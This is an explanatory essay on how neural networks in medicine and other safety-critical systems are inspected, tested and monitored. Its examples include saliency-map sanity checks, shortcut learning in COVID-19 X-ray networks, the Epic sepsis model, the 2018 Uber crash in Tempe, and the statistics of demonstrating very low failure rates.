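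The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

The asthma pattern was visible in the new model, and an expert could remove it by setting the asthma score to zero. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s, and the researchers suspect that they too result from faster and more intensive care. The heart rate curve revealed a flaw in the data. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, and no recorded value was between 40 and 120.

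Reading a model works best when the reader already knows what to expect. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggested that retirement might explain the first jump, but they could not tell whether the second was real or an artifact of the model. Larger models are also harder to inspect. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the team's model of hospital readmissions has 4,456. To show that the larger model was readable, they went through the six most important terms for each of three patients, which is a much weaker check than looking at every curve.

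### How saliency maps and feature attributions work

Feature attribution gives each of a network's inputs a number for its contribution to one particular output. Researchers use it on networks that read X-rays, where plotting a curve for each input would be useless because individual pixels have no medical meaning. For an image, they display the numbers as a heatmap called a saliency map.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the network's score S would change if input i changed slightly. Training also computes gradients, but with respect to the weights. The icing unit in the introduction had a weight of 4 for humidity and 2 for cold, so the gradient of its weighted sum is (4, 2) for every input.

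Gradients fail when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the brightness is the whole reason for the score. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline input x′ and averaging the gradient on the way to the actual input x:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

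In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline of 0 to the input of 2, and 0 for the rest. The attribution is the change in input times the average gradient, 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full score.

The attributions depend on the baseline. The icing unit's inputs were 0.9 for humidity and 0.8 for cold. Compared with drier air at the same temperature (0.5 and 0.8), humidity gets an attribution of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and cold gets 0. Compared with equally humid air at freezing point (0.9 and 0), cold gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and humidity gets 0. Both explanations are correct for their baselines, but a user who doesn't know which baseline was used could easily misread them.

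Other methods change where or how the gradient is calculated. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has combined pixels into larger patterns, so it produces a coarse map. Guided backpropagation traces the gradient back to the pixels but discards negative values at each ReLU unit, which gives sharper pictures.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A sharp saliency map may contain little information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recalculating the maps after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change a great deal.

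Randomising the network's layers changed the maps produced by plain gradients and Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after randomising several parts of the network, but the map no longer correctly distinguished pixels that counted for the label from pixels that counted against it. The outline remains because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which carries shapes from the image into the map.

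In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used its shape. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. A doctor might take a heatmap that traces the outline of a lung as a sign that the network has found disease there, even though the map shows only the lung's edge.

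The tests also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of images. Passing doesn't prove a map is right either, because nobody knows what the correct map for a real image looks like. Based on a separate comparison with radiologists, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar concluded in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

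### How researchers found shortcuts in COVID-19 networks

Saliency maps can still suggest what to investigate. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) used them to examine networks like those developers built early in the pandemic. The researchers trained the networks on 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH, so the networks could tell the two groups apart by source instead of by signs of disease. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain.

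The team then calculated integrated gradients for each image, averaged over many baselines instead of one. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that show left and right, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. The researchers also trained another network to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into convincing X-rays with it, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers.

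To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The marker from the COVID-19 image multiplied the predicted odds of disease in the image without COVID-19 by about a million. The opposite swap divided the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four of these raised the odds in the image without COVID-19 more than the marker did, and none lowered the odds in the COVID-19 image more. These effect sizes come from a single pair of images, but the experiment is much better evidence than the maps because it changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

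DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explanation methods before a network reaches the clinic. In their study, the external test had already revealed a problem, and the maps helped to identify it. Their case is stronger for shortcuts that work at many hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at most hospitals, a network could rely on signs of the patient's sex and keep its accuracy in an external test. The team found that networks could reliably recognise sex on X-rays from new hospitals, so a network could use this shortcut.

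Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast could reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available set of X-rays. It found no such shortcuts in three sets that medical professionals had curated. This kind of check rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

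### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation makes a network safer only if it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor accepts 80% of both its right and its wrong outputs. If explanations only make the doctor more trusting, raising both rates to 90%, the doctor will accept 81 right outputs instead of 72, but also nine wrong ones instead of eight.

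According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to a model's advice, without necessarily making them better at recognising bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure. When they received outputs from a deliberately biased model, along with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop was measured with biased advice and explanations together, so it does not show that the explanations themselves did harm.

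The effect of explanations also depends on the user. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. Explanations may therefore be least safe for members of the public, who are the most likely to want them.

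*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of AI help for specialists who score sleep recordings, cites two more encouraging results. In one, radiologists were more accurate when the explanation pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. In the other, less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations. This does not necessarily contradict Xu's results, because overall accuracy can rise even if people follow more of the wrong advice, provided the model is usually right.

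A hospital also needs to know whether an explanation adds anything to the confidence score that the network already produces. If strange-looking heatmaps appear only when confidence is low, staff could check the low-confidence cases and ignore the heatmaps. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) set out to make this comparison on X-rays from a different hospital, and found no earlier study that had done so. All of these experiments come from medicine. Plant operators might respond differently, since they have to judge sensor readings quickly and may receive many false alarms.

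### Readable models or better tests?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models when the stakes are high, rather than try to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is wrong for one output in ten, the user can't tell which one. Saliency maps are also limited because they show which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same on a picture of a dog.

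Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by 1% at most. Being able to read the models helped more, because it led the team to errors in the data. The pneumonia results support her, and so do the linear regressions that beat an autoencoder on the Tennessee Eastman faults. Her argument is weaker for images, where she accepts that deep learning brought major gains. She expects researchers to make image models partly readable without losing accuracy, but such models would still be much harder to read than a list of 56 curves.

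The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should rely on treatments and tools that have passed careful tests, whether or not anyone can explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons had a persuasive theory for removing as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, but clinical trials later showed it was false. Choosing a readable model over an opaque one harms patients if the readable model misses more disease. Ghassemi and colleagues also put rigorous validation ahead of explanation, which they consider an unreliable guide to individual patients.

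London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. The model correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and the mistake was planning to use it for a different decision. The remedy is to decide what use the data can support, test the model for exactly that use, and allow no other. With full records of each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London also warns that readability may lead people to mistake a model's patterns for causes.

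This is a good account of what went wrong, but no one can correct the mismatch until someone notices it. The pneumonia researchers noticed it because they could read a rule. They could not have safely tested the model for its intended use until they had removed the asthma pattern. When a proper test would endanger patients, a readable model is worth some loss of accuracy.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend readable models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". Bean's trial of language models supports their case, since it showed that accuracy alone doesn't help a patient. It is less clear whether explanations would close the gap between a model and its users. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and models more accurate together. Critics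 quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* say that such explanations create only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. The experiments so far give the critics somewhat more support.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) treats opacity as a problem only if it stops a model from working in new places or stops doctors from making good decisions with it. This makes the dispute easier to settle, because researchers can measure the first effect with external tests and the second with trials. The lack of an explanation is a weak reason to reject an image network that has done well in both. When a model takes in a few dozen named measurements, developers should at least try a readable version, since it may be just as accurate.

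### Failures that inspection catches and failures that it misses

The table compares inspection with two kinds of test. The third row is the hypothetical shortcut that DeGrave's team described.

| Failure | Held-out records | Another hospital's records | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk for asthma patients because of their past treatment | Missed | Missed if treatment is similar there | Caught in a readable model |
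| COVID-19 predicted from markers on the X-ray | Missed | Accuracy falls, but the cause is unclear | Caught with maps and swapped markers |
| COVID-19 predicted from the patient's sex | Missed | Missed if the same pattern holds there | Hard to see on a map |
| Scores too low on a new type of scanner | Missed | Caught if the hospital uses that scanner | Missed |
| Too many false alarms where disease is rare | Missed | Caught if disease is as rare there | Missed |

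Inspection is most useful when an error is built into the records, because every test on those records will then count the error as correct. It is of little use for measuring how often a network fails. A heatmap could show that a network relies only on the lungs, as it should, but finding out that the network still misses a third of pneumonia cases would require counting the cases it detects and misses.

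## What happens to networks in use

A network in regular use handles far more cases than any trial, so it meets conditions that are too rare for a trial to include. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 cases will probably not turn up in a trial of 10,000 patients, but a network that handles a million cases a year will meet it about ten times.

The conditions of use also change. A clinic buys a new camera, a plant replaces a sensor, or people who have grown used to a network check its outputs less carefully. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time, and it can make a network less accurate even if its weights stay the same. Tests done before installation can't measure these later changes.

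But evidence from use is often poor. Researchers running a trial try to establish the correct answer for every patient, whereas in ordinary use nobody may ever find out that a network missed something.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body reacts to an infection so strongly that it damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it as soon as possible. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

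Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. The table below is based on their counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
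| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Doctors had also spotted many of the cases it detected. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold also can't explain the model's AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers every threshold. Epic itself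 reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*.

A better explanation for the gap is that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, called imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by picking up the doctor's suspicion. Researchers quoted in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) thought some of the model's data did reveal such suspicions. This is a shortcut like those in the X-ray networks, and it does not help a doctor who needs a warning before suspecting an infection.

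The model was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network. It computes one weighted sum, like the icing unit in the introduction, and its training penalises large weights. The lesson still applies to neural networks, because a more complicated formula would not have corrected the definition of sepsis or removed the antibiotic orders from the inputs. The model was also proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to find these problems.

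### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses decision trees, follows an international definition of sepsis, and can be trained on each hospital's own patients. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that work had begun in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's criticism can't have prompted it.

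Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each health system, they chose the threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
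| Alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more cases than Emory does, so each hospital needs its own test. The number of alerts also remains a problem, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

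A model with many false alarms can still help if staff respond to it well. MetroHealth, one of the four health systems, reported that emergency patients flagged by an Epic warning system received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. The study tested the warning and the staff's response together, so another hospital could install the same software and see no benefit.

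### How a model's warnings change its own data

A successful warning can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 40 of those cases, the hospital will record only 60, and the share of correct alerts will appear to fall from 50% to 30%. If the hospital then retrains the model on these records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

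The opposite can happen too. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case because of the alert. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show how much those alerts had already changed doctors' behaviour.

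Hospitals could measure drift more reliably by comparing the model's predictions for a random sample of patients, including those without alerts, with diagnoses made without knowledge of the model's score. These checks take staff time, but without them a fall in measured performance could mean either that the model has got worse or that it is preventing disease.

### Google's eye-disease network in Thai clinics

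Nurses in Thailand photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google had developed a network that could detect diabetic retinopathy in minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to see how the network worked in practice.

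The software was set to reject poor images instead of risking a wrong result, and it rejected about a fifth of all images in the first months. Poor lighting was a common cause. A pupil opens wide in a dark room, which lets the camera capture more of the retina, but many clinics had no room they could darken. Clinics also had to send the images to the network over the internet, so a slow connection held up the queue.

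These problems took up patients' time. Patients were told to see a specialist if the software rejected their image, which could mean another journey and another day off work. Some nurses considered such referrals unnecessary when they could see nothing wrong in the picture, but Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to read the images, so their judgement was not a dependable substitute.

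A fieldwork study like this one can't show how many patients the network helped or harmed. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 Thai patients and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Even so, 31.5% of patients were referred, some only because their images were unreadable or their eyesight was poor. Specialists checked every image, a safeguard that would be hard to maintain where specialists are scarce.

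### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked how well doctors do without such a system once they have grown used to it.

Researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

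Loss of skill is only one possible explanation for the drop in adenoma detection. In the later period, doctors used AI for some patients and not for others, and patients were not assigned at random, so those examined without AI may have been less likely to have adenomas. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible causes.

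A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
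|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill might fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced ones gained months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

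The Polish result is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but not enough to conclude that AI makes doctors worse. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and compare the unaided work of both groups over the same months.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

Most evidence from use doesn't come from planned studies. It comes from reports that something went wrong. To turn these reports into a failure rate, an investigator would need two further numbers:

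failure rate = reported failures / (share of failures reported × number of uses)

Suppose a regulator has 50 reports of a network failing. If clinics used the network a million times and reported half of its failures, it failed 100 times, or once in 10,000 uses. If they used it 100,000 times and reported one failure in twenty, it failed 1,000 times, or once in 100 uses. The same 50 reports are consistent with failure rates that differ by a factor of 100.

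Regulators seldom know how many patients a network has been used on or how often it has failed. Lists of approved products don't show how many patients each product is used on. Failures may also go unnoticed. If a network and the doctor both miss a tumour, there is nothing to report until the patient becomes ill, and by then nobody may connect the illness with the network. A rise in reports could mean that a network has got worse, that more clinics are using it, or that a news story has made people more alert.

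Records of problems with AI-enabled medical devices are incomplete. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 such devices, and found nothing for 826 of them. Yet manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices in the study. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but an empty record is weak evidence that a device is safe.

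Reports are still useful for finding out how something fails. One well-investigated case can be enough to show that a certain failure is possible.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects a product or takes it off the market because of a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared, nearly all through a route that does not require a prospective test on people. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 came within a year of clearance.

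Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Validation would probably have prevented some of these recalls, but this association does not show how many. Devices were not randomly assigned to be validated, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect recalls.

Hardware is one such difference. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can overheat or break whether or not anyone tested its algorithm on patients. Lee and colleagues allowed for the type of company, the medical field and the period of clearance, but not for hardware.

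Ren's team found raw recall rates of 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for hardware and many other factors, they estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely. For devices whose records did not say whether a study existed, the risk of recall was 1.39 times as high as for those with a study, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference.

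Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Their products may be worse, or they may sell more units, so that more customers can notice a fault. A small company that never checks its product in use may not recall it even if it is faulty.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the system had recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

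| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Not moving, or travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
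| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time for the car to stop. At 44 miles per hour, the car would have needed about 41 metres to stop within the system's braking limits, a distance it covered in just over two seconds. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

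A wrong label need not have been fatal, because a system that kept Herzberg's earlier positions could have predicted her path without identifying her correctly. This system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object with no history after each change, even though the sensors had been tracking her across the road.

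Other design decisions removed the remaining protection. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If braking within the set limits could not prevent a crash, the system would not brake harder to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving.

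That left the operator to act, but she was looking down towards her phone and got no alert when the delay began. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The agency regarded her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It found that Uber had done too little to counter this.

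Testing the classifier on more images might have improved the labels, but it would not have revealed that the software discarded an object's history or that the operator was distracted. Uber later changed the software to keep that history and to brake hard even when it could not prevent a crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company said the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging, but the company produced the result itself, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash.

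### Runtime monitors and what they miss

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a network's inputs or outputs during use and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop proposed a monitor for inputs unlike the training data and demonstrated it on a network that measured the flow of oil in pipelines. The idea is to estimate how densely the training examples cover the area around a new input x:

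p(x) = [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − x_N)] / N

Here x₁ to x_N are the training examples, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when x is close to an example and almost zero when x is far from it. If p(x) falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the input as unfamiliar. In the introduction, a broken sensor reported 300% humidity and the icing unit responded with near-certainty. No training example would be near 300%, so p(x) would be close to zero and the monitor would reject the reading.

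Density is hard to estimate for images because they have thousands of pixels, so engineers often use other measures of unfamiliarity, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The Tennessee Eastman results showed that such a monitor can work well for one fault and badly for another.

Monitors also raise false alarms, and someone has to deal with every warning. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 2% of ordinary ones, about 95% of its warnings will be false, for the same reason as in the disease test in the introduction.

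A network can also be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. The pneumonia network could use the hospital as a shortcut on ordinary X-rays, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would pass them all. A monitor on the outputs can catch some errors of this kind. In Tempe, for example, the label for one object changed at least five times in just over four seconds. A simple rule could have slowed the car when the label kept changing.

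The fallback for when a network's output can't be used matters as much as the monitor. Epic recommends disregarding its new sepsis model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because the early scores are unstable. The hospital then has to detect sepsis in these patients without the model during that hour. The rule is sensible, but in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues it excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught only about 42% of all cases.

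The right fallback depends on the task. A diagnostic network can withhold a result if someone examines the patient soon enough. A network driving a car at 44 miles per hour can't safely stop producing outputs unless a simpler system can halt the car or a person is warned early enough to act. Engineers should test the fallback under the conditions that trigger it, including with an operator who has had nothing to do for the past hour. If the fallback is a doctor, the hospital also has to make sure the doctor does enough unaided work to stay good at it.

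## How much evidence is enough, and what regulators ask for

Safety engineers set a target for a system's maximum failure rate based on the harm a failure would cause. In aviation, a failure that could destroy an airliner must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

For industrial plants, the standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets failure targets per hour for functions that act all the time, and per demand, meaning each time the function has to act, for those that wait for an emergency.

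| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A pressure switch fails when a part wears out, and manufacturers can count such failures, but software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, and that its failures look random only because the inputs vary. The same is true of a neural network with fixed weights.

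Standards bodies have been wary of using failure rates for software. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, its highest safety integrity level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of that standard recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

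### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has passed them all, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became unlikely, with a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A network that makes no mistakes on 300 scans could still be wrong on 1% of scans. The same rule works for hours of operation.

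| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test raises the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Hours in service build up faster than hours of laboratory testing, but a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would still need a century to reach 3 billion.

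Testing can still take impractically long if developers correct each error they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. At that pace, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The projection would be even less reliable for a network, because retraining it to correct one error can change its behaviour on other inputs.

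Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system receives one input a month, but a tester can run ten a second, so testing it to the same target would take just 16 days. Diagnostic networks have some of this advantage, since they can process stored scans quickly, but it is hard to find enough scans with reliable diagnoses. A target of one error in a million would require 3 million such scans, about 15 times the number of screening visits in the London retinopathy study.

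### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system doesn't change. A network that reads a sensor every second produces 3,000 outputs in 50 minutes. The plant hardly changes in that time, so these outputs may amount to only a few independent trials, as with segments cut from one bearing recording.

If the trials don't represent real use, adding more of them doesn't help. Suppose a car's network fails in 10% of cases in freezing fog and never otherwise, and freezing fog makes up 1% of its use. Its true failure rate is then one in 1,000. Someone who tests it only on clear days will never see a failure, and after 3 million trials will claim a rate below one in a million.

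After an update, developers have to start gathering evidence again unless they can show that the earlier results apply to the new version. PRAIM was a large study, but it covered several versions, so it provides less evidence about any one of them than its size suggests.

Testers also have to notice each failure. If they recognise only half, n trials with no recorded failures put an upper limit of about 6/n on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. They may recognise fewer than half when the failures are diseases or faults that the network missed.

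### Combining several networks

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by installing spare parts that fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined whether this approach could work for software. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority answer. If they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs (3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶). At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 90 million hours.

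If the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in any hour could be as high as about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. Networks trained on the same data may well share even more weaknesses, since a condition missing from the data is missing for all of them.

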